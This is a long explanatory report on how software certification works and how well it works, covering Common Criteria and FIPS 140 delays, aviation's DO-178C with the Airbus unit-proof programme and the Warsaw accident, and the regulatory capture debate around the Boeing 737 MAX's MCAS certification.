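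All this testing has probably made smart cards harder to attack. Roche's company found that attacking a protected chip directly, without knowing how it works inside, is usually very hard, and Roche had to practise on a programmable card with a similar Infineon chip. But makers of these chips also keep the hardware and software simple, and nobody has separated the effect of certification from that of simple design.

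### When a certified product changes

A certificate covers one version of a product. After a minor change, the vendor can apply for a maintenance update by sending the authority a confidential analysis of the change's impact. A major change requires a new evaluation. Installing the newest version of a flawed component usually protects uncertified software, but in a certified product it may mean paying for another evaluation.

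Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance updates issued after vulnerabilities were found in certified products. One update changed the instructions to keep a vulnerable feature switched off, which suggests that the feature was still in the product. Another, issued three years after certification, fixed three vulnerabilities that were already public when the product was certified. Several vendors argued that a vulnerability lay outside the target of evaluation but gave their reasons only in the confidential analysis, so the customers at risk could not check whether the arguments were sound.

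EUCLEAK shows how recertification works when the flaw is clearly inside the target. Roche reported it in April 2024, and by late July Infineon had written and tested a patch. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security then issued three new certificates for TPMs with updated software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. The new certificates didn't repair chips already in use. The office said that some finished products could be updated, while the owners of others might have to manage the risk.

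### The queue for cryptography

The best public figures on delay come from FIPS 140, a separate scheme that covers only cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data or sign messages. US policy required evaluated products with cryptography to pass this scheme too. Accredited laboratories test the modules, and reviewers at NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security check the laboratories' work. The reviewers have validated more than 5,000 modules since the programme began, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016).

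In 2020 the backlog for validating cryptographic modules under FIPS 140 was nearly two years. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* (2024) reports that reviewers began handling modules under the new version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, in 2022, but only 19 had passed by February 2024. The programme then offered interim certificates that lasted two years instead of five. According to atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024), the wait was shorter because reviewers checked these modules less rigorously, which lowered assurance.

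The ordinary queue has since become shorter. In September 2025, 236 modules were in process and, by one laboratory's estimate, only about 15 people were working on the programme. The laboratory's presentation (Lawlor, 2025) describes a plan to eliminate the queue by mid-2026, partly by reviewing some simpler modules less broadly. In early 2026 a NIST official put the backlog at about six months, though the latest 30 validations had taken 348 days on average, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The official said the progress came despite staff losses.

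On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* had 182 entries. Of the 174 shown in detail, only 12 were waiting for a review to start, and 8 of those had waited less than a month. The other four, all from the memory maker SK hynix, had waited 11 to 15 months. Most other modules were under review or going back and forth between the laboratory and the reviewers, which can also take a long time. SafeLogic's encryption module reached the programme on 19 May (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*) and was still at this stage six months later. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, an Intel module that was in the queue by June 2025 spent at least 341 days there, and a Google module that was in it by January 2026 spent at least 192.

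These figures leave out the time that a module spends in the laboratory. For OpenSSL, an encryption library that a great many products use, the full delay was about 19 months. The version with new algorithms designed to resist quantum computers came out in April 2025 and received its FIPS certificate in November 2026. Hurst (2026) writes in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* that even after certification, a vendor needs a separate submission to add an operating environment to the tested ones. He counted 854 certificate records under FIPS 140-3 by December 2026, of which 23 covered either of the two main new algorithms.

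The shortage has mattered more since 21 September 2026, when certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 became "historical". Under NIST's rules, US and Canadian agencies may use modules with these certificates only in existing systems. Agencies setting up new systems may therefore have to wait for the algorithms that their governments want them to adopt.

Much of the delay comes from people reading hundreds of pages of documents that computers can't easily search. NIST wants to reduce validation to days, and its cybersecurity centre is testing a system in which laboratories submit structured evidence, as NCCoE's *New Publication* (2026) describes. Automation should help with tests that have a clear pass or fail, but finding the EUCLEAK flaw took a specialist two years. A scheme for AI-written code would need rules for which program changes can be approved by automated checks alone.

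## How does aviation approve flight software, and does it work?

Aviation authorities approve flight software as part of an aircraft or engine, and they judge it mainly by the requirements, reviews and test results that developers must produce. The safety record is very good. When Daniels (2014) reviewed the accident history in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, more than 22,000 jets were in service, and nobody had attributed the loss of one in passenger service to a software failure. But that record leaves out accidents in which the software did exactly what its requirements specified, and nobody knows how much of the success is due to DO-178C and its predecessors.

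The first version of the guidance appeared in 1982, DO-178B in 1992 and DO-178C in late 2011. DO-178C kept most of DO-178B and added supplements on newer techniques, so evidence about the older version is still relevant. A manufacturer may propose another way to meet the regulations, but it must convince the authority that its method serves the same purpose.

### From a possible failure to a list of objectives

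Before anyone writes code, engineers list the ways each aircraft function could fail, including by acting when it shouldn't, and rate the worst effect. That rating sets the software's level, which determines how many objectives the developers have to meet. The rates and counts in the table come from *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011).

| Level | Worst effect of a fault | Tolerated rate per flight-hour | Objectives in DO-178B |
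|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion | 66 |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margins, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million | 65 |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margins | 1 in 100,000 | 57 |
| D | Minor: a nuisance to the crew | No figure | 28 |
| E | None | No figure | 0 |

DO-178C raised the total for Level A to 71, of which 43 concern verification.

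The figure of one in a billion comes from arithmetic. Suppose that 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has 10 systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in 10 ways, there are 100 possible catastrophes. For the fleet to be unlikely to suffer any of them in its lifetime, each can happen at most about once in 100 × 10 million, or one billion, flight hours.

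The objectives specify what developers must achieve but not how. For example, spoilers are panels on top of the wing that rise after landing to reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway. A system requirement might be that they never rise in flight. A high-level software requirement then defines when they may rise, for instance when both main landing-gear legs carry weight or the wheels are spinning fast. Programmers write the code from low-level requirements, which describe how each function handles the sensor signals. At every step, reviewers compare the new document with the one it came from. Testers write their tests from the requirements. They run the tests on the compiled program, partly because few developers qualify a compiler as a trusted tool.

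The developers must also be able to trace every requirement forward to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. If a programmer adds a function that no requirement mentions, the reviewers have to question it even if it works. Some objectives require someone other than an item's author to check it, and there are more of these objectives at the higher levels. The checker can be a colleague at the same company.

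### No certificate for software alone

"Software is not actually certified," said Cofer (2012), then at the avionics maker Rockwell Collins, in the conference talk *DO-178C*. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies complete aircraft and engines, and considers software as part of them. Guidance from the European regulator EASA, *AMC 20-115D*, also applies to equipment that EASA authorises separately, but such equipment still needs approval for the aircraft that will carry it. Developers can reuse the evidence for some components, such as an operating system, from one aircraft to the next.

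Regulators insist on evaluating the whole aircraft because many hazards arise when systems interact unexpectedly. In 2009, as a Boeing 747 took off from Johannesburg, false signals that the engines' thrust reversers had unlatched caused panels at the front of the wing to retract. Those panels provide extra lift at low speed. An evaluation of either system alone could easily have missed this hazard. Under Common Criteria, by contrast, evaluators certified a network camera on the assumption that nobody hostile could reach its network.

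Evaluating the whole aircraft gets harder as systems become more connected. Older aircraft had separate computers for the autopilot and the flight management system, so a faulty computer could send bad data to the other but couldn't stop it from calculating. On modern aircraft, many critical functions share the same computers and network. Rushby notes that the configuration file alone for such a system can run to hundreds of thousands of lines.

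### The Level A coverage rule

Testers need some way to decide when they have tested enough. At Level A they must achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means showing, for each condition in each decision in the code, that changing this condition alone can change the result. The spoiler rule has three conditions:

(A and B) or C

A means the left leg carries weight, B means the right leg does, and C means the wheels are spinning fast. Four tests are enough, with T for true and F for false.

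| Test | Left leg (A) | Right leg (B) | Wheels (C) | Do the spoilers rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | T | T | F | Yes |
| FTF | F | T | F | No |
| TFF | T | F | F | No |
| TFT | T | F | T | Yes |

Tests TTF and FTF differ only in A and give different results, so A affects the result. TTF and TFF show the same for B, and TFF and TFT for C. MC/DC therefore needs only four tests here, while testing every combination would take eight. The difference grows quickly with more conditions. A decision with 10 conditions usually needs 11 tests under MC/DC, compared with 1,024 to test every combination.

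These tests catch many mistakes. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the spoilers would rise in FTF and the test would fail. But if the programmer had put the brackets in the wrong place and written "A and (B or C)", all four tests would still pass, and they would satisfy MC/DC for the faulty code too. The spoilers would wrongly stay down only when the left leg carried no weight and the wheels were spinning. A proof would have to cover that case, so it would fail and expose the mistake.

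Rushby thinks that MC/DC also has two less obvious benefits. Testers must write the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code, so they can reach full coverage only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code. Measuring coverage also reveals code that no test reaches, which may be code that nobody asked for. A new technique could test the program equally thoroughly and still lack these benefits.

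### What the evidence costs

A 2009 cost estimate for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, gives productivity figures for each level, based on industry experience. The last column converts these to hours, assuming an eight-hour day.

| Level | Lines of code per person per day | Hours per line |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3–12 | 0.7–2.7 |
| B | 8–20 | 0.4–1.0 |
| C | 15–40 | 0.2–0.5 |
| D | 25–64 | 0.1–0.3 |

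Productivity within Level A varies fourfold, and an efficient Level A team can write code faster than a slow Level B team. A line of Level A code costs about two to three times as much as a line at Level B and five to eight times as much as one at Level D, when slow teams are compared with slow teams and fast with fast. Some of this difference is probably because the software itself is harder to write, since flight controls are more complicated than a maintenance log. Other cost models in the same report gave more optimistic estimates.

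One Level A project falls within the range. A Brazilian company that finished the software for an aircraft's electronic flight controls in 2017 recorded 270,560 hours for about 170,000 lines, or 1.6 hours a line. The company had used a standard cost model to plan for 31 months, but the work took 54, and staffing peaked at 55 people during verification. Tools generated some of the code, so handwritten code might have taken more time per line.

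For comparison, LOCK's trusted computing base took about 0.9 hours a line including its formal work, and seL4 took about 2.8 hours excluding new tools. These projects didn't count the same work, but ordinary Level A development clearly isn't a low-effort alternative to formal methods. Verification accounts for most of the cost. Airbus put it at about 70% of its avionics software development costs in 2018 (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, *Formalise to automate*, 2018). Projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on all other development, or about 88% of the total, according to a NASA document cited by Moy and Ledinot (2013) in *Testing or Formal Verification*.

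### How Airbus replaced some tests with proofs

A lot of this money goes into unit tests, which check one function at a time. Airbus engineers traditionally worked out each test and its expected result by hand from informal requirements, and colleagues reviewed the tests. In the late 1990s the company tried a proof tool called Caveat on C code. *Applying Formal Proof Techniques to Avionics Software* (Randimbivololona, Souyris and colleagues, 1999) concluded that the tool could significantly reduce the testing effort. *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* (Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, 2006) describes how Airbus then replaced unit testing with what it calls unit proof for a critical A380 program. Airbus later used unit proof for parts of the critical software on the A400M military transport and the A350 airliner.

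Much as in the code proofs for SHOLIS, an engineer states what each function may assume about its inputs and what must be true when it finishes. The engineer writes this contract before the C code, and the tool then tries to prove that the code meets it. Brahmi and colleagues give a real example, a function that reports whether a data transfer has finished. Its contract requires it to read the hardware's status register exactly once and return "busy" if the busy bit is set, "error" if only the error bit is set, and "OK" if neither is. The tool proved without help that the function meets this contract.

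Unit proof checks each function separately, relying on assumptions about the other functions it calls. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues acknowledge in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that this method misses errors where those assumptions are wrong. They knew of no cost-effective way to prove that a whole avionics program meets its requirements, so Airbus still tests the integrated program on the real computer. These tests also find hardware faults, which is useful because a new aircraft often has new computers.

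Under DO-178B, Airbus had to persuade the authorities to accept unit proof as an alternative method. DO-333, the formal methods supplement published with DO-178C, made such substitutions an official option. Test coverage means nothing for a proof, since nobody runs the program, so developers must show four other things:

- They have proved every requirement concerned and justified the assumptions behind each proof.
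- The requirements are complete, in that they specify a result for every possible input and state the conditions for every output.
- No output depends on an input that the design doesn't allow it to depend on.
- The program contains no code without a requirement.

People still have to look for unreachable code, because no practical tool can find all of it. The second item is also limited, because the developers can check that the spoiler rule gives an answer for all eight combinations, but no formal method can detect that they left out a sensor they should have considered.

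Airbus has since built its design process around these proofs. By January 2020, about 60 developers had used the new process on three products (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2020, *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering*). They had written 3,315 C functions and proved 98.5% of them, leaving the rest and 230 assembly routines to unit tests. For 10% of the C functions, someone had to supply a property that stays true each time a loop repeats, and for 2.3% someone had to help the tool finish a proof. Developers needed 12 days of training, whereas LOCK's mathematicians usually had graduate degrees. Airbus made the process mandatory for all new avionics software it develops in-house.

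The savings are less well documented. Moy and Ledinot write that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, especially when engineers later change the program, but they give no figure. In 2018 Airbus was aiming to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75% but had not reached that target. Brahmi and colleagues expected a 50% cut on the first two projects but had no definite measurements. All these accounts come from Airbus staff or their collaborators, and Moy's employer, AdaCore, sells proof tools. Still, Airbus has to meet delivery dates, so it would have little reason to make the method mandatory if it were an expensive failure.

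### Why few others followed

There seems to be no public count of companies that have replaced tests with proofs, but published accounts repeatedly cite the same few. Dassault Aviation used proof experimentally to check that the flight-control software of its Falcon business jets handles abnormal inputs. This replaced a manual analysis that took about a person-month per release. Setting up the tools took about as long, so the savings began with the second release. Lockheed Martin used SPARK, the language of SHOLIS, on the C-130J military transport from 1997, according to Military Embedded Systems.

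Rockwell Collins used formal methods alongside conventional tests. Its engineers translated the English requirements for a cockpit display into 563 precise properties and used a tool to check a model of the software against them. They found 98 errors this way, then tested the generated code as usual. A company can thus benefit from formal methods without asking a regulator to accept them in place of tests.

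The rules discouraged such requests for years. Many of DO-178B's verification objectives used the word "test", and a company proposing an alternative had to show that it met the objective's purpose, which the document often left out. DO-333 removed much of this difficulty in late 2011.

The economics also favour companies like Airbus. Brahmi and colleagues write that even at Airbus, proof had a limited effect on costs until the company formalised its designs, because engineers spent so much effort preparing the tools' inputs. Airbus built its own languages and compilers to fix this, and could spread the expense over many programs that it would maintain for decades. A supplier with one small product would find it much harder to do the same, and would still have to pay for tests on the hardware.

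Airbus said it aimed to lower costs while maintaining safety. Conventional testing already seemed to remove most coding errors, so unit proof could do little to make aircraft safer.

### The landing at Warsaw

The spoiler rule is a simplified version of one on the Airbus A320. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway, fast and with a tailwind. Its right landing gear leg touched down about nine seconds before its left. Until the left leg touched down, it carried no weight and the wheels weren't spinning fast enough, so the spoilers stayed down. The thrust reversers, which also depended on both legs, didn't work either. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, and two people died.

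During those nine seconds, the inputs to the spoiler rule matched test FTF. A tester would have written "no" as the expected result, the program would have produced "no", and the test would have passed. The A320 entered service in 1988, before DO-178B, but neither full MC/DC coverage nor a proof that the code met the requirement would have made a difference. The requirement was meant to keep the spoilers from rising in flight, which can cause a crash, but the people who wrote it had not allowed for a landing like this one.

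Daniels says that in most computer-related airliner incidents, including Warsaw, the software correctly follows a requirement that turns out to be unsafe in circumstances nobody foresaw. Rushby concludes from incident reports and anecdotal evidence that essentially all failures of flight software come from bad requirements and none from programming errors. He suspects that many arise in the handover from the engineers who analyse the aircraft's safety to those who write the software requirements. He proposes using formal tools on the requirements and adding simple monitors that check for violations of safety rules during flight. A monitor that used the same mistaken rule about landing gear wouldn't have helped at Warsaw.

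### How good is the record?

Daniels says that no loss of an aircraft in passenger service has been ascribed to software failure. The A320 destroyed at Warsaw doesn't contradict this, because its software did what it was specified to do. Moy and Ledinot word the claim more carefully, saying that since 1992 nobody has attributed a death to software that implemented its requirements wrongly. All these statements predate the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

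Less serious events show that Level A software isn't perfect. In 2005 a Boeing 777 pitched up unexpectedly near Perth after a unit that supplies flight data failed. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and landed normally. In 2008 an upset involving software seriously injured people on an Airbus A330 off Western Australia. Rushby calls some of the flaws described in such incident reports egregious and wonders how they got through DO-178B.

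He also points out a gap in the logic of the levels. The aircraft's safety targets are failure rates, but DO-178B asks for evidence that the software is correct, and simply asks for more of it at higher levels. Few people have studied how more evidence of correctness produces a lower failure rate. Rushby takes up an answer that Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood had proposed more than a decade earlier, which is to ask how likely the software is to be perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Then

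P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and demand enough testing to show that the chance of imperfect software failing is below 1 in 1,000. Aviation in effect assumes that imperfect software will fail, so it relies entirely on the software being unlikely to be imperfect. On that assumption, for Level A software to fail less than once in a billion hours, its chance of being imperfect would also have to be about one in a billion.

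Rushby doesn't believe that DO-178B alone achieves the official target. From the incidents, he estimates that recent flight software may fail about once in 10 million hours, or more often. He also thinks that extensive testing of complete systems, which DO-178B doesn't count, could bring the chance that imperfect software fails below 1 in 1,000. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that Level A software is imperfect. The calculation is rough and mixes failures per hour with failures per use, as he partly acknowledges. It still suggests that the official target overstates what DO-178B alone achieves by a very large factor.

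Daniels found no public data on how many defects remain at any level. The best evidence he could cite was a 2003 article by Andy German, who had examined C-130J software with static analysis, which looks for errors without running the code. German found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B. Programming language mattered more, with C consistently the worst and SPARK the best, at one anomaly per 250 lines.

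German's result is too weak to show that Level A code is no better than Level B code, because it comes from one aircraft and many anomalies are harmless. If Level A code is no better and costs two or three times as much, much of the extra money is wasted. The two levels share 65 objectives under DO-178B, and Level A adds only one more, MC/DC, along with more independent checking. A comparison with Level D, or with software written under no such rules, would be a better test of whether the process works.

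### Competing explanations

The process itself is probably why there are so few coding errors. Backup systems and alert pilots can stop a software fault from becoming a crash, but the fault would usually still appear in an incident report. If coding errors were common, those reports should contain many of them, but Rushby and Daniels find very few. DO-178B's tests repeatedly compare the program with its requirements, which should catch such errors.

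The companies might have written good code anyway. Only a few firms build aircraft systems, and Rushby notes that most have long experience and a strong safety culture, so they try to follow the purpose of the guidance as well as its wording. Boeing and Airbus have traditionally worked closely with their suppliers. The regulator also delegates much of its checking to the manufacturers' own employees, who may know the system better than an outsider.

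Aviation also changes slowly. Passenger aircraft are similar enough for one set of rules to suit them all, and new generations arrive only every 10 or 20 years, so the committees have time to update those rules. Investigators examine accidents and incidents thoroughly, and their findings are used in later standards and designs. This may be why the same unsafe requirement rarely causes a second accident. Medical devices are far more varied, and Rushby doubts that a single standard would work as well for them.

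Redundancy and pilots help explain why so few faults lead to crashes. Regulations require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, so designers add backups. Identical copies of a program share bugs, so a backup must work differently to protect against software faults. The pilot of the 777 near Perth was a backup of this kind. Daniels worries that the industry has relied on automation less than it supposed, and that crews are becoming less able to take over when automation fails.

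These explanations predict different results as the industry changes. Rushby reports that manufacturers have outsourced a lot of software to companies with no tradition of safety culture, and supervise subcontractors less closely than before. Flight software has also been doubling in size about every two years, so even a constant rate of faults per line would mean many more faults per aircraft. If coding errors remain rare under those conditions, the written process must explain much of the success, whereas a sharp rise would mean that the culture around it mattered more.

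Some companies want to simplify the rules by dropping objectives that seem unnecessary, but Daniels warns that they could remove one that prevents accidents. He proposes an experiment in which one team would verify an existing open-source program, such as OpenSSL, to Level D. A second team would verify it to Level C, then B, then A, and the researchers would count the defects found for the effort spent at each level. This would show what the extra objectives find in the code. It would be a poorer test of how well DO-178C prevents accidents like Warsaw, because OpenSSL doesn't control an aircraft, so its requirements can't be wrong about what keeps one safe.

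## Who checks the checkers, and how were earlier regimes captured?

In most certification regimes, the checkers depended on the firms they checked for their fees, their salaries or their knowledge of the product. The worst known consequences came in aviation, where the US regulator let Boeing approve most of the 737 MAX itself and missed a design fault that contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Independence from vendors did not prevent other problems. Government evaluators who were not paid by vendors delayed products for years, and the NSA very probably planted a weakness in an encryption standard.

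### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule worth millions to a few firms may cost each member of the public only pennies, so only the firms organise. One of his examples was the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the 1930s, which tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks and where railways had less to fear from road competition.

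Later economists doubted that the theory explained so much. Richard Posner complained in 1974 that it could fit almost any outcome after the fact, and Sam Peltzman argued in 1976 that regulators also need the support of consumers, so no industry gets everything it wants. In 2013 Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed that anyone alleging capture should show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry worked to cause that shift. By this stricter test, a regulator that makes mistakes because it has too few engineers isn't captured.

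A firm can gain influence over certification by paying its examiner or by knowing much more than its regulator. Established firms can also write standards that burden their rivals, and a government agency can shape a standard to serve its own interests.

### Laboratories that vendors choose and pay

Under the US Common Criteria scheme, vendors chose and paid the laboratories that evaluated their products, so a laboratory known for being difficult risked losing customers. The scheme's validators checked each evaluation, and GAO reports that NIST's accreditation programme also reviewed each laboratory every year. Accreditation can show that a laboratory is competent, but it doesn't remove its incentive to be lenient.

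Vendors also have a lot of control over what the laboratory examines. *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice*, by Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier, covers the security targets of 1,532 certified products and another 344 under maintenance agreements. On average, only 14% of certified products followed a protection profile, the template that makes similar products comparable. Two databases with the same assurance level could be certified for very different security functions. If buyers can't easily compare certificates, they have no way to reward a vendor for choosing a stricter examination.

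The vendor also decides whether to have later versions checked. Kaluvuri and colleagues found that 22% of certified products were under a maintenance agreement, or about 15% excluding smart cards. Among databases certified at one common assurance level, 25% of those under maintenance had a known vulnerability, compared with 85% of the rest. Maintenance may not be the cause, because more careful vendors may be more likely to pay for it, and the flaws may lie outside the certified configuration. The researchers also point out that the agreement under which countries accept each other's certificates doesn't prescribe any monitoring of how the laboratories work.

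None of these figures shows that laboratories went easy on the vendors who paid them. The best evidence that payment matters comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire their own environmental auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to assign auditors at random to a random group of factories, pay them a fixed fee from a central fund, and repeat some of their pollution measurements as a check. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment alone mattered. Repeating a pollution reading is also much easier than checking how hard a laboratory looked for security flaws.

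### The case for letting manufacturers check themselves

The FAA has delegated certification work to industry for more than 50 years. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, reports that most aviation authorities do the same. Under the present US system, which began in 2005, the FAA authorises a company to act for it, and selected employees, whom this section calls representatives, decide whether parts of a design meet the regulations. The FAA is supposed to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and stay directly involved in anything new or safety-critical.

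Scale is the strongest argument for this arrangement. Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. The FAA would have to recruit many specialists to take over the work, and many of the people who know these aircraft well already work for manufacturers. An engineer who knows a system from the inside may also notice problems an outsider would miss.

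In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to official figures cited in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Delegation was extensive from 2010 to 2018, and US airlines had only one passenger death in that period. This record makes it hard to argue that delegation is always reckless, though it doesn't prove that delegation is safe.

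The weakness is that the representatives work for the company whose design they judge. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Boeing had a lot of money at stake because it had agreed to cut the price of each 737 MAX for Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had an option on 191 more.

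### How MCAS got through

To compete with a more efficient Airbus, Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines and mounted them further forward and higher on the wings. In some manoeuvres this made the nose tend to rise too far. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

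In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed, in conditions that airline flights don't normally meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 managers approved a version that also worked at low speed and could repeatedly move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees. Boeing had already used a safer form of MCAS on an Air Force tanker, where it had at least two sensors, acted once per activation and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the control column.

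In both crashes, a faulty sensor read too high and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down, more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The FAA (2021) listed the use of a single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review.

A proof that the MCAS code matched its detailed design would probably have succeeded, as it would have for the spoiler software at Warsaw. But Boeing also had a broader requirement that MCAS "not interfere with dive recovery". A proof of that property would have failed once it allowed for a faulty sensor, but somebody would have had to ask for the proof and express the requirement mathematically.

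The table shows what the House committee found about events inside Boeing and at the FAA.

| Date | Inside Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to react to an unwanted MCAS activation and calls the result "catastrophic" | Boeing doesn't share the result, and no rule requires it to |
| June 2013 | Employees plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system, to avoid "greater certification and training impact" | A Boeing representative agrees to the plan, and the committee finds no evidence that anyone told the FAA about it |
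| 30 March 2016 | Managers approve the stronger MCAS, and hours later Boeing asks to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | An official agrees without knowing about the new version |
| June 2016 | A representative raises concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation, but colleagues discount them | The representative doesn't tell the FAA |
| November 2016 to January 2017 | Boeing submits safety analyses that cover MCAS | The FAA, which had kept the right to approve them, gives it to Boeing |

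In January the FAA rejected one of these analyses because it needed corrections, and at the same time authorised Boeing to approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft two months later.

### A hazard rating that depended on the pilots

Boeing rated a wrong activation of MCAS as "hazardous", so its probability could be no more than 1 in 10 million. The safety analysis reached this target by multiplying two numbers:

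P(MCAS fails) × P(aircraft is in the relevant flight conditions) ≤ 1 in 10 million

It set the second probability at 1 in 1,000, so the system could meet the target even if its own chance of failure was 1 in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that this approach wasn't standard. The 1 in 1,000 figure came from guidance that the review's members understood to be for choosing flight tests. Without that figure, a system that only just passed would miss the target by a factor of 1,000.

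The rating also assumed that pilots would respond correctly and quickly. Boeing's documents gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds and described a reaction slower than 10 seconds as catastrophic. If Boeing had rated the failure itself as catastrophic, relying on a single sensor should have been unacceptable, because regulations don't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe.

Boeing did not update this safety analysis when it added the low-speed function. Its engineers considered high speed the critical case. They also assumed that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would correct the stabiliser each time.

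Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. In a 2020 letter to the committee, it wrote that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA about the system by name and called it "new", and that FAA staff had observed the stronger version in flight tests. The committee accepts that Boeing provided information about MCAS. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the description was scattered over several documents, and that the certification documents wouldn't have told FAA specialists which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. The review's members believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

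### Was the FAA captured?

The House committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, blamed "regulatory capture". Republicans on the committee called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded more cautiously that extensive delegation isn't unsafe in itself if the regulator stays involved, and that a shortage of FAA staff may have contributed. The FAA commissioned the review, but nobody who had worked on certifying the MAX took part.

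The FAA delegated the safety analyses for a new function that its specialists didn't fully understand. This mattered more than the share of work it delegated, which can't explain the failure. That share rose from 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 (87%) in November 2016, but this was less than the 94% reported for the four manufacturers in 2018.

On Carpenter and Moss's test, the MCAS decisions look more like dependence than capture. The 2013 plan is good evidence that Boeing employees wanted to avoid scrutiny, but FAA specialists who didn't know how MCAS worked can't have knowingly put Boeing's interests first. Other decisions are better evidence of capture. The committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing on the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for the 787. In a draft FAA survey from 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification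 service thought outside influence on the agency was too strong and affected safety. Hiring more engineers would help with dependence, but not if managers can overrule them whenever a manufacturer complains.

### Delegation after the crashes

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that operates critical flight controls or changes the flight path without a command from the crew, which would include MCAS. The FAA must approve each new representative. It must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before it delegates decisions on novel critical features. Representatives may contact the FAA directly, and supervisors who interfere with their work face penalties.

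The Act also set up a panel of experts, which published its findings on Boeing in February 2024. The panel found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety culture. Boeing had reorganised how the representatives were managed to make interference harder, but the panel concluded that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and layoff decisions.

The FAA still delegates certification work to Boeing. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years. That September it proposed fines of $3.1 million, partly over an allegation that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to approve a 737 MAX that didn't meet standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. Later that month, the FAA said Boeing could again issue final airworthiness certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. The FAA had taken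 over that job for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly, so they wouldn't reveal a fault in the design.

### Do established firms use standards against rivals?

There is little evidence that large software vendors have used certification to shut out competitors. Evaluation costs weigh more heavily on small vendors, but that doesn't show that large ones planned it. Protection profiles could in principle exclude competitors, but Kaluvuri and colleagues suggest that vendors often ignored them because following one brought no advantage in the general market.

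Aviation is a closer example. A new aircraft must meet the latest regulations, but a modified version of an old one can keep some older rules. Some of the requirements for the 737 MAX dated from 1967. The FAA also accepted Boeing's argument that a modern system for ranking and displaying crew warnings would be impractical and too expensive to install, although such systems have been common in newly certified aircraft since 1982. A newcomer with a fresh design would generally have to pay for improvements that Boeing could avoid. But the rule also has a reasonable public purpose, because it lets manufacturers improve proven aircraft without redesigning everything, and nothing suggests Boeing created it to keep competitors out.

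Established firms have often wanted weaker rules. For example, European companies opposed compulsory formal methods. If governments required proof for AI-written code, the companies that sell proof tools would have the clearest interest in a strict rule.

### A standard with a suspected back door

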